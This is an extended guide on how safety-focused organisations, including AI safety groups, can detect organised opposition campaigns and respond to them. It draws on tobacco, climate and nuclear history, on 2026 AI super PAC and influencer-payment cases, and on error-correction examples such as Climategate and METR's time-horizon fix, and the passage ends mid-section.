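# Responding to organised opposition campaigns against safety-focused organisations

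## Background: what an organised opposition campaign is and what the evidence can show

An organised opposition campaign is a coordinated, funded and sustained series of attacks on an organisation or its claims. The attackers plan together or take direction from a common source, someone pays for their staff, advertising, research or lawyers, and they continue after the organisation first replies. Independent criticisms that agree are not a campaign, even if many arrive in the same week.

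Safety-focused organisations are research groups, advocacy groups and regulators whose main work is to identify or reduce a danger. They attract organised opposition because their findings can reduce an industry's sales or lead to rules that some people reject on principle. Health and climate scientists have faced such campaigns for decades, but the political fight over artificial intelligence (AI) is newer. In the United States, investors and executives from the AI industry fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Part of the industry also wants preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

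AI safety organisations have different things to lose. Researchers who test AI systems, or study how they might cause serious harm, depend on their credibility, while advocacy groups exist to change policy. An exaggerated reply to an opponent may help an advocacy group get a bill passed but ruin the credibility of a researcher who signed the reply.

### Campaigns, criticism, dispute and lobbying

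Lobbying becomes part of an organised opposition campaign when the same interest also spends money and time discrediting the people who supplied the evidence for a bill. Many campaigns use a front group, a body that appears independent but that an undisclosed interest funds or directs. A company can also run a campaign entirely in its own name. A trade association that asks legislators, under its own name, to reject a bill is lobbying openly, as safety groups do too. A journalist who finds a mistake in a safety report and publishes it is an ordinary critic. Scientists can also argue over data and methods for years, sometimes bitterly, without anyone organising the dispute.

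Some campaigns are more tightly coordinated than others. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, describe the opposition to US climate policy as an "amalgam of loosely coordinated groups", including corporations, trade associations, think tanks, foundations and public relations firms. They attribute this opposition only partly to commercial motives. They write that many conservatives see climate change as a licence for wholesale government intervention in the economy. Someone who believes that doesn't need to be paid to oppose a carbon tax. Sincere people can therefore take part in an organised campaign, and some of what they say may be correct. The definition covers how the attackers behave and leaves open whether their claims are true.

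This distinguishes it from the more familiar charge of denialism. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* quotes a definition of denialism as the "motivated, systematic use of rhetorical tactics" to create an impression of legitimate debate where a reasoned consensus exists. To support the charge, an accuser has to show both the consensus and the motive. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* warns that critique can be hard to distinguish from denial, especially when the critic comes from another discipline, and that false accusations may further erode public trust in scientists. An organisation that wrongly calls a critic a hired opponent runs a similar risk of losing public trust.

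### Four fields with a longer record

Cigarette companies have fought health researchers, advocacy groups and the World Health Organization (WHO) over the evidence that smoking kills and over taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws. *New century* (Stillman and Wipfli, 2005) lists the companies' methods, including using front groups, obscuring the science and threatening to sue media that carried whistle-blowers' accounts. It also reports that a WHO expert committee found the companies' subversion of its work had done "significant harm" to public health worldwide.

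Climate scientists became targets after James Hansen of NASA told the US Congress in 1988 that human-caused warming had begun. According to Dunlap and Brulle (2020), opponents first promoted uncertainty about the problem, then attacked the science, and more recently the scientists' integrity. Much of this opposition came from think tanks. Brulle and Aronczyk cite a count in which conservative think tanks were at least partly responsible for 92% of the books sceptical of climate science published between 1972 and 2005.

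Vaccine opponents are mainly activist groups with no product to protect. They target vaccine researchers and health agencies and claim, contrary to the evidence, that vaccines are toxic and cause autism. *Denialism* (Smith, 2010), a review of Michael Specter's book of the same name, mentions that the infectious disease researcher Paul Offit received death threats for his scientific work.

Nuclear power is an unusual case because the regulator was both target and attacker. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics called its safety rules too weak. By 1974 the attacks were so strong that Congress decided to abolish the agency and give its regulatory work to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *Our History*. The AEC had also fought its critics. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory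 the AEC funded, calculated that the radiation dose it permitted would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation specialists sided with the AEC on the numbers. According to a sympathetic obituary, The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*, the agency later removed the funding for twelve of Tamplin's thirteen staff, a step that the scientific disagreement did not require. The NRC's short history of nuclear regulation calls some of the AEC's critics "well informed and responsible" and others "one sided and inaccurate".

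### Ways of responding

An organisation under attack has three basic responses: it can rebut in public, stay silent, or build a coalition.

A topic rebuttal answers a claim with facts about its subject, while a technique rebuttal identifies the misleading method of argument. Suppose a cigarette company claims that higher taxes always lead to smuggling, and cites one country. A topic rebuttal would present the smuggling figures, and a technique rebuttal would point out that the company picked a single unrepresentative example. An organisation that expects the claim can also warn people before they encounter it, which psychologists call prebunking or inoculation.

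Strategic silence is a deliberate decision not to answer a claim in public, so as not to spread it. The organisation can still respond privately, such as by briefing funders or giving a journalist the documents. The weakness of this approach is that outsiders cannot tell whether the organisation has chosen not to answer or has no answer.

A coalition is a group of separate organisations that agree to act together on a stated aim. It gives them greater numbers and speakers whom the opponent has not yet discredited. But the members have to agree on wording, and each may have to answer for the others' mistakes.

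Correction, legal defence and exposure are supporting responses. Correction is the proper response when the critic is right. Legal defence covers responding to subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, and to lawsuits brought to punish public speech, known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). Brulle and Aronczyk describe how the Wise Use movement, a network of US groups opposed to environmental restrictions, used SLAPPs to impose legal costs on activists. An anti-SLAPP law lets a court dismiss such a suit quickly. Exposure means publishing who pays for a campaign or how it works. Like coalition building and legal complaints, it is a counterstrategy, which aims to weaken the campaign itself, whereas a rebuttal deals only with a claim.

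### What each kind of evidence can prove

Randomised experiments on audiences provide the strongest evidence, but they answer the narrowest questions. In a typical design, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, show everyone a false claim, show one group a rebuttal as well, and then ask everyone what they believe. Because chance alone decided who saw the rebuttal, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the rebuttal. Researchers report this difference as an effect size (written *g* or *d*), which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. An effect size of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. If people rate their willingness to vaccinate on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect size of 0.2 is a shift of 4 points in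 the average. An organisation cannot learn from such a result whether the shift would last through a month of hostile advertising, or whether a legislator would react as a survey participant did.

Comparisons between countries draw on the real behaviour of large populations. When similar scares reach several countries, as happened with the HPV vaccine in the 2010s, researchers can compare what the authorities did and how far vaccination rates fell and recovered. But the countries also differ in how much people trust their government, how clinics or schools deliver the vaccine, and when the scare began. With only a handful of countries, no statistical method can reliably separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the response.

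Case histories show the order of events and suggest how one led to another, but they cannot show what would have happened otherwise. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described the damage done by pesticides, the chemical industry and its trade association launched a large public relations campaign against her methods and findings. Brulle and Aronczyk think the campaign failed because the findings were too well researched and perhaps too damning. They may be right, but President Kennedy and several scientific and political bodies also took up the issue, and a single history cannot show how a careful book would have fared without their involvement.

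Internal documents are the best evidence that a campaign was coordinated and of what its organisers intended. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release more than 47 million pages, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*. The archive is incomplete, because companies have destroyed some documents and withhold others as legally privileged. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* notes that most of the documents retrieved predate 2002 and that the collections exclude companies that were not part of the litigation. Even a surviving email may have several meanings, or reflect one manager's ambition rather than company policy. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* still considers such documents better evidence than interviews, in which executives can give self-serving answers.

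Documents do not prove that a plan worked. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* found that the companies' scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated extensively on what they presented to an expert committee, but concluded that the written record alone could not establish that their presentations had produced a particular outcome. There is no comparable archive for AI, so claims about who directs whom in AI politics rest largely on spending disclosures, court filings and journalism.

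### Outcomes, impacts and missing failures

*Advocacy counterstrategies to tobacco industry interference in policymaking* (Matthes, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a review of 30 studies, separates the immediate effects of an action, which it calls outcomes, from the long-term effects, which it calls impacts. A Thai ministry's return of a Philip Morris donation under pressure from health advocates was an outcome, while a lasting change in the law would be an impact. One Finnish study found that advocates' complaints about the industry led first to a conditional fine, an outcome, and some years later to a tighter advertising ban, an impact. Only a few of the 30 studies drew such a direct link between advocates' actions and a change in policy.

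Many of the studies also described campaigns that the health side won. Matthes and colleagues suspect that researchers are more likely to study successes and journals are more likely to publish them. Suppose that 100 groups expose an opponent's funding and 30 of them get the law they want. If researchers write up half of the wins and a tenth of the losses, the published studies will cover 15 wins and 7 losses, and exposure will seem to succeed 68% of the time when the true figure is 30%. Even the true figure would not show that exposure caused the wins, since some of those groups might have won without it.

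### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Applying lessons from one field to another assumes that opponents in both behave alike. The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that hard-line opponents of research on vaccines, nuclear fallout and other subjects had used "identical strategies" to those seen in climate and tobacco. Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016) replied in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science* that the two psychologists had supplied no evidence for this. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to AI, where the record is short.

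The dangers also differ in how well they are established. Tobacco's harm could be counted. Stillman and Wipfli put it at over 5 million premature deaths a year in 2005, from a product that eventually kills half its users. Some harms from AI are also on record, such as fraud with cloned voices. But the largest risks, such as people losing control of systems more capable than themselves, are partly forecasts, and experts disagree about them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton warns that AI could take over from humans and LeCun has dismissed that fear. An AI safety group therefore mostly cannot answer an attack by pointing to a settled consensus, as a health agency can, and rejecting the group's forecast does not in itself make an opponent a denialist.

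Nuclear power in the 1960s is a closer comparison. By the end of that decade utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, but operating experience extended only to about 200 megawatts. Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, told a congressional committee in 1967 that nobody really expected an accident that released radioactive material, but that no one could "say with full certainty that it will not occur". Regulators and critics were arguing over an event that neither had seen in a plant of that size. The comparison is imperfect because engineers could at least run experiments on the cooling systems.

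The two sides' funding sources are less clearly separated in AI than in tobacco. Some AI safety groups have funders with ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for example, has funded AI safety work and also invested in the AI company Anthropic. A grant that both parties disclose does not make the recipient a front group, because a front group hides the interest behind it. An opponent can still reasonably ask what the funder stands to gain.

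## Finding out whether an attack is organised and who is behind it

An organisation under attack at first sees only hostile posts, an article on an unfamiliar website or a critical report. To tell whether these belong to an organised opposition campaign, it has to find out whether the attackers are acting together, who, if anyone, pays them, and whether the payer knew what the attackers were doing. Each question needs its own evidence, because twenty people can post the same sentence without being paid, and a company can hire a contractor who then does things the company never asked for.

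### Collecting and comparing the attacks

Staff should start by logging each attack, recording the exact wording, the time, the account or outlet, any links and any declared payment or employer, and saving a copy in case the author deletes the original. They should also log criticism that looks independent, because a collection of only suspicious posts will look coordinated whether or not it is.

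They can then compare wording and timing. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) points to suspicious similarities between posts by over a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a US bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, which publishes its investigations as Model Republic. He wrote that the similarities "hint at" a coordinated effort. Similar wording alone rarely supports a stronger conclusion, because people copy from the same press release or from each other. The evidence is stronger if the posts share an odd mistake found in no public source, or appear together on a day with no relevant news.

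The accounts' behaviour can also help show whether an attack is organised. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report on a network of accounts on X, plotted the date of each account's first post. The accounts had an average of 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. They posted only replies to other people and never answered when someone replied to them, which is rare among real users.

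Tracking links are even better evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* examined posts by more than 80 influencers who had promoted mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Their shortened links all passed through the same intermediate address, which logged the influencer and the campaign. Many then led to pages whose addresses named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, as the source of the traffic. People who simply held similar opinions would not end up sharing such links. The links identify the marketing firm but not its client. Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims, and three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. The firm declined to comment.

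### Following the money and the staff

US super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used these filings to trace advertisements by two committees, one courting Democrats and the other Republicans, to the same super PAC, Leading the Future. It had $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

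The funding trail often ends at a "social welfare" nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Leading the Future has one, called Build American AI. But so does the other side: Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules and has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic, is also a social welfare nonprofit, so an organisation cannot treat this legal form as a sign of a front group. Outgoing payments can be just as hard to follow. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

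When election filings don't show who is behind an attack, investigators turn to other public records. Columbia Journalism Review reported that researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute, used tax filings and court records to connect a site called Restoration News to the political network that funds it. Company registrations, client lists and job histories can also help. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* reported that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, was attacking prominent critics of AI from an account whose profile mentioned only work in "tech and public policy". Shared staff are weaker evidence than a payment because political consultants work for many clients at once.

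The most direct way to find undisclosed payments is to ask people who received an offer. An influencer who turned one down may still have the invitation, the price and the suggested script.

### Comparing the actions with a known campaign

Tobacco researchers have a checklist for recognising industry campaigns, called the Policy Dystopia Model. It is named after the industry's habit of predicting disaster if a health measure passes, such as mass job losses or a "nanny state". Its developers drew on two systematic reviews and separated the industry's arguments from its actions, according to *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference* (Zatoński, Bertscher and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the model to study opposition to South Africa's 2018 draft tobacco bill, which parliament had still not adopted in January 2025. Most of the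 South African examples below come from the paper's interviews.

| Kind of action | What companies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition management | Recruit allies, or create groups that look independent | Tobacco companies in South Africa built alliances with other businesses |
| Information management | Produce, spread or suppress evidence | They tried to influence the official assessment of the bill's impact |
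| Direct access and influence | Lobby officials, or offer money and positions | An industry representative said managers donate to parties in "their personal capacities" |
| Litigation | Sue, or threaten to | Philip Morris brought an international claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging |
| Reputation management | Present the company as a good citizen | Philip Morris gave the Thai ministry the donation that it later returned |
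| Illicit trade | Take part in the smuggled cigarette market | Some interviewees suspected both large and small South African companies of involvement |

The model is useful for deciding where to look. If a hostile report appears, for example, an organisation can check whether its sponsor has also lobbied on the same bill. But a match proves little, because researchers built the model from campaigns they already knew to be the industry's, and safety groups also lobby, sue and form coalitions. The South African study's evidence is also uneven, since only two of its 21 interviewees represented the tobacco industry. Illicit trade has no obvious counterpart in the dispute over AI.

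The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition shows how two of these kinds of action can work together. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a report classifying second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Philip Morris executives wrote to one another that they wanted to discredit the report, but they recognised that a campaign about smoke alone would look self-serving. The company's public relations firm, APCO Associates, therefore set up a coalition against "junk science" in general. A former governor of New Mexico chaired it, and it covered a range of subjects unrelated to tobacco. APCO advised launching it away from the largest cities, where reporters were more likely to ask hard questions. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz documented this in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2001, using the company's own files.

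An observer in 1993 would have seen a respectable chairman and some plausible complaints about government science. The hidden funding and direction that made the coalition a front group became known only years later, from the company's files.

### Grading the finding

Because the evidence is usually incomplete, the organisation should grade each part of the finding separately. A link to a payer is established if a document, an official filing or an admission names the payer. It is probable if several independent pieces of evidence point to the same payer and no innocent explanation fits them all. If the case rests on similar wording, timing or shared contacts, the link is only possible, and the organisation should keep collecting evidence and make no accusation. Before settling on a grade, it should put the finding to the accused and record the answer. What the payer knew is a separate part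 of the finding and usually gets a lower grade.

### Three AI cases from 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers sums such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI was a threat. One of the agencies, SM4, had invited Lorenz to take part, and several other influencers confirmed similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group hostile to large technology companies, reprints long extracts from the article. In these, two influencers labelled their videos as advertisements but did not say who was paying, although the press release calls the advertisements "undisclosed". The campaign's sample script was about China and did not attack any safety organisation.

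Build American AI's role is established, since an SM4 employee described the campaign and Lorenz obtained the group's briefing document for influencers. OpenAI's role is disputed. The company told Lorenz that it had given neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future "funding or any other support", and it describes Brockman's donations, which are on record, as personal. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Leamer had named OpenAI among his group's "corporate funders". OpenAI and Leamer are both in a position to know whether the company gave money, so an organisation should report both statements.

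The second case concerns two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, describes how Lorenz and Johnston connected both to Build American AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI. "Jonathan Doomer" posed as one of them and used violent language. One of its posts paired a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed "doomer" rhetoric for the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If an industry contractor wrote the "Jonathan Doomer" posts, the contractor was adding to that rhetoric.

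According to Transformer, Build American AI then admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. The admission establishes the link to a contractor, but not who approved the posts or whether anyone intended them to discredit the safety movement. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* went further and stated as fact that the super PAC had paid for the accounts "to push false-flag calls for violence". That may be true, but the admission supports only part of it, and a research group that repeated the claim would risk its credibility if the rest proved false.

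The third case began when a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asking for written answers for a story on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no trace of such a reporter. There is strong evidence that software wrote most of the site. Johnston ran its 94 articles through a program that detects AI-written text, which classed 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's publicly readable code also included a button for generating a story draft and settings for an "AI interviewer". Corrections to a typical article took 44 seconds from first to last.

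The evidence about who paid for the site was much weaker. Patrick Hynes, a public relations executive, had shared the site's articles and was quoted in one. His firm listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, while others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency or Republican candidates. Johnston wrote "If I'm right" before stating his conclusion, and Landymore, in *Pressing Matter*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

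Leading the Future replied that a third-party vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. This partly confirmed the connection Johnston had inferred from the chain of contacts, but the claim that the super PAC knew about it remained an allegation. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) observed that such denials may be damage control or may be true, because layers of contractors give everyone involved a way to deny responsibility.

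Few people seem to have read Acutus (Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it), but it could still do damage. The site reported that it had asked every listed client of a firm run by the AI safety advocate John Sherman whether they would keep working with him. An organised attack can start from a real remark, and the pretext here was Sherman's suggestion on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI.

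### Mistaking sincere critics for paid ones

After a few such discoveries, an organisation may begin to suspect that all its critics are paid. Its opponents make the same mistake. David Sacks, while serving as President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) summarised as an alleged $1 billion plot. Safety groups do have wealthy donors, but polls find distrust of AI among voters of both parties, and people who agree with a funded group did not necessarily get their opinions from it.

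The same reasoning applies to people on the industry's side. Build American AI has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each. The word "grassroots" is misleading, but people who signed up after seeing an advertisement may fully agree with what it said. One of the few accounts that shared an Acutus article belonged to a regular critic of the AI safety movement. Sharing an article is not evidence of payment, so a diagram connecting that critic to Leading the Future would be unfair.

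Proof that a critic was paid doesn't settle whether she believes what she says, since industries often fund people who already agree with them. An organisation can check what she said before she was paid. It can also limit itself to statements it can verify, such as "she received a grant from the company", and avoid claims about her motives, such as "the company pays her to say this".

### When the other side says it is the victim

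James Enstrom, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a study with Geoffrey Kabat in the *British Medical Journal* in May 2003. They had followed Californians from 1960 to 1998 and found no significant link between second-hand smoke and deaths from tobacco-related disease. The American Cancer Society had started the study in 1959. The Center for Indoor Air Research, funded mainly by US tobacco companies, provided money for the last stage, and the paper disclosed this.

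Enstrom (2007), in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, describes the reaction as "a coordinated effort" by the Cancer Society and Stanton Glantz, who had helped uncover the Sound Science coalition. He cites the kind of evidence an investigator would look for. Before the journal's press embargo ended, Glantz emailed the Cancer Society's press release to his mailing list and organised a press conference to "debunk" the study. Enstrom says the critics had not yet seen the full paper. More than 150 letters, mostly negative, then appeared on the journal's website, and by his count only about 3% referred to the study's data.

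Much of this was coordinated, and the Cancer Society had staff and money. If the effort was also sustained, as Enstrom maintains, it would count as an organised opposition campaign with a health charity among the attackers, but that would not make his study right. The Cancer Society's main scientific objection was that second-hand smoke was so common in 1959 that the study could not separate exposed people from unexposed ones. Enstrom answered with a 1999 survey of surviving participants, in which 43.5% of men and 61.7% of women who had never smoked, and whose spouses had never smoked, reported no regular exposure. But the survey covered only survivors, who were describing their exposure decades after the study began, so it only partly resolves the objection. In 2006 the US Surgeon General reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease.

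Enstrom also compared his critics to Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose false theories Stalin's government backed. The comparison is badly exaggerated. Soviet geneticists lost their posts and some lost their lives, whereas the *British Medical Journal* kept Enstrom's paper in print and its editor publicly defended publishing it. He had a better case against the Cancer Society's label "Tobacco Industry Study", which left out the society's role in starting the research.

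## Checking whether the criticism is right, and correcting errors

Criticism can be correct even when it comes from a paid opponent, who may look harder for mistakes than a friendly reader would. The organisation should therefore check the claim before it drafts a rebuttal, because publishing a rebuttal commits it to a position. If that position turns out to be false, the organisation has to correct the original error and explain why it denied it. The denial looks dishonest, even to readers who might have put the original error down to haste, because the organisation could have checked the claim first.

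Staff are most tempted to skip the check when they believe the critic wants to damage them. Phil Jones, director of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, once refused to give a critic temperature data, asking why he should when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Scientists test each other's work by trying to find something wrong with it. In *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee sympathised with Jones's frustration but called his actions "inevitably counterproductive".

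### The East Anglia emails

CRU had only three full-time academics, but it produced one of the world's main records of land temperature. In November 2009 someone copied more than 1,000 emails and 3,000 other documents from its backup server and released them online, less than three weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen. The police never identified the thief, so nobody can say whether the theft itself was part of an organised opposition campaign.

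Critics who read the emails accused the scientists of manipulating temperature data, keeping opponents' papers out of journals and official reports, and deleting emails to avoid releasing them under freedom of information law. In the most quoted email, from 1999, Jones described using "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline", which many people took to mean a decline in global temperature.

The university learned of the breach on 17 November but had no statement ready when the story reached the world's press three days later. Its first statement covered the theft and the police investigation but did not answer the allegations. On 24 November Trevor Davies, the pro-vice-chancellor for research, defended the unit's science and said the university would not accept Jones's resignation. He said that over 95% of the raw data had been publicly available for years and that "we are quite clearly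 not hiding information". The same day, the university promised an independent review that would cover its handling of freedom of information requests. Jones stepped aside as director on 1 December, and two days later the university named Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, to lead the review.

The inquiries largely upheld Davies's defence of the science. The "decline" was in tree-ring data, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before thermometer records began. The data had tracked measured temperatures well until about 1960, but did not rise with them after that. For a graph in a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had cut off the tree-ring data and continued the line with thermometer readings. The parliamentary committee concluded that "trick" meant a neat method, and that Jones could hardly have been concealing a problem he had discussed in *Nature* the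 year before. Russell's team, the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review (2010), agreed that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. But it found the graph misleading, because neither the graph nor its caption explained what Jones had done.

The review team also tested the more serious charge, that CRU had fabricated the warming. The team downloaded station data from public sources and calculated the global averages itself, with and without the adjustments scientists make when, for example, a station has moved. All the curves agreed closely with CRU's.

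The review gave less support to Davies's claim about not hiding information. It found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness", by the university as well as the scientists. It said CRU should have published a clear list of the weather stations it used, and that its replies to reasonable requests had been "unhelpful and defensive". It also found evidence that staff might have deleted emails to keep them from people who might later ask for them. The parliamentary committee accepted that climate scientists did not usually publish all their raw data and code, and that some national weather services had forbidden CRU to share theirs. But it thought CRU could have avoided many of its problems by putting the available data online early, as NASA had done.

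The critics were wrong about fraud but largely right about secrecy. The university would have had a stronger case if it had defended only the temperature record, which others could verify, and waited for the review it was promising to address the complaints about access.

### How far public trust fell

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change, its perceived danger and trust in scientists all fell significantly between the two surveys. According to an earlier working paper on the second survey, the Climategate emails had contributed to the decline, but the loss of trust was mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. Americans overall still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

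Most people had not followed the story closely. In a June 2010 survey described in Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails, and 71% of those recalled no details, so roughly one American in ten could name any.

Surveys taken weeks after the event cannot show how long the damage lasted, and the recession may also have pushed climate change down people's list of worries. In a 2014 study of web searches, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found sharp rises in sceptical searches around the time of the emails and of the glacier error described below, but no effect lasting more than a few months. Searches measure interest rather than trust, so this is only indirect evidence that the public's reaction was brief.

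### The Himalayan glacier date

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a volume of more than 900 pages on the effects of warming. One paragraph stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. The paragraph also said that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. A 1996 study had given those figures for all glaciers outside the polar regions, and by 2350.

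In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by Vijay Kumar Raina, a former deputy head of the Geological Survey of India, who found no abnormal retreat of Himalayan glaciers. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Raina had probably understated the retreat, since many of the glaciers were losing ice, but his paper gave good reason to doubt the rapid collapse the IPCC had predicted. Pachauri could have had the sources for the IPCC's paragraph checked in an afternoon.

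Other scientists did check them, and on 20 January 2010, about ten weeks after Raina's paper appeared, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated. It expressed regret that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It also reaffirmed its broader conclusion, which did not depend on the 2035 date, that glaciers were shrinking, with serious consequences for water supplies.

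By then journalists and bloggers were searching the report for other mistakes. They found that it listed 55% of the Netherlands as below sea level, when the correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk of river flooding. A Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong figure. Other alleged errors proved unfounded or minor.

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. The council reported in August that the assessment process had been successful overall, but that the IPCC had responded too slowly to the errors. Expert reviewers had questioned the glacier paragraph in draft, and neither the authors nor the editors had dealt with their comments properly. The council recommended giving the editors more authority, labelling sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and creating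 an executive committee that could act between the IPCC's full meetings.

In 2011 the IPCC set up such a committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a written procedure for handling reported errors. The procedure assigns responsibility for examining each claim, and it doesn't count differences of opinion or findings published after the report as errors. Without the exclusion for later findings, an opponent could present any new result as proof that the old report was wrong.

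### A procedure for checking and correcting

Both institutions defended themselves before they had investigated. An organisation can avoid this by at first saying only which claim it is checking and by what date it will publish the result. The people who did the original work should supply their records and explain them, but someone outside the team should decide whether the claim is correct.

How independent the check needs to be depends on the accusation. One statistician with access to the code can often settle a disputed calculation within days. An accusation of dishonesty needs reviewers who have taken no public position, and they can be hard to find. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, left Russell's team on the day of its launch, after critics found an interview in which he had defended the CRU scientists.

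In *Climategate Inquiries*, the sceptical writer Andrew Montford argued that all three British inquiries were hurried and that their organisers took too little care to make them independent. One of his complaints concerned the separate panel on CRU's science, chaired by the geologist Lord Oxburgh. The Royal Society, which helped to set up the panel, had let CRU suggest papers for it to examine. This objection to the procedure is reasonable, but it does not invalidate Russell's own calculation, which anyone could repeat. The parliamentary committee had also recommended that Russell's team question witnesses in public, but the team declined and published notes of its interviews instead. An organisation can reduce such suspicion by asking its critics to name the papers or calculations that most need checking.

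If the criticism is right, the organisation should publish a dated correction giving the old figure, the new figure and the cause of the mistake. It should keep the original version available, because silently replacing a page could lead critics to accuse it of a cover-up. It should also send the correction to anyone it knows has used the wrong figure, including advocacy groups and legislators.

The organisation should then release the data and code behind the work, or give a specific reason for each part it withholds. This may expose further errors. John Graham-Cumming, a professional programmer, told the parliamentary committee that he had found a bug in the code for CRU's temperature record. Such discoveries are unwelcome during an attack, but releasing the data and code lets outsiders check the result for themselves.

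Finally, the organisation should redo the analysis without the faulty part to see which of its conclusions the error affects. CRU could point to other groups that had reached similar results by different methods, but an AI safety group may have only one experiment behind a headline claim. If the claim no longer holds, the group has to withdraw it.

### METR's correction of its time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, made and documented such a correction in March 2026. Its best-known measure is the "time horizon": the length of task, timed by how long skilled people need, that an AI model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each model a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The predicted chance of success is

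p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR made the mistake when estimating *h* and *β*. Its code included regularisation, a penalty used to stop a curve from following random variation in the data. This penalty pushed *β* towards zero, which made every curve too flat. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. Flattening the curve moves the 50% point to even longer tasks and makes the model look more capable than it is. The penalty tended to make weak models look less capable than they are.

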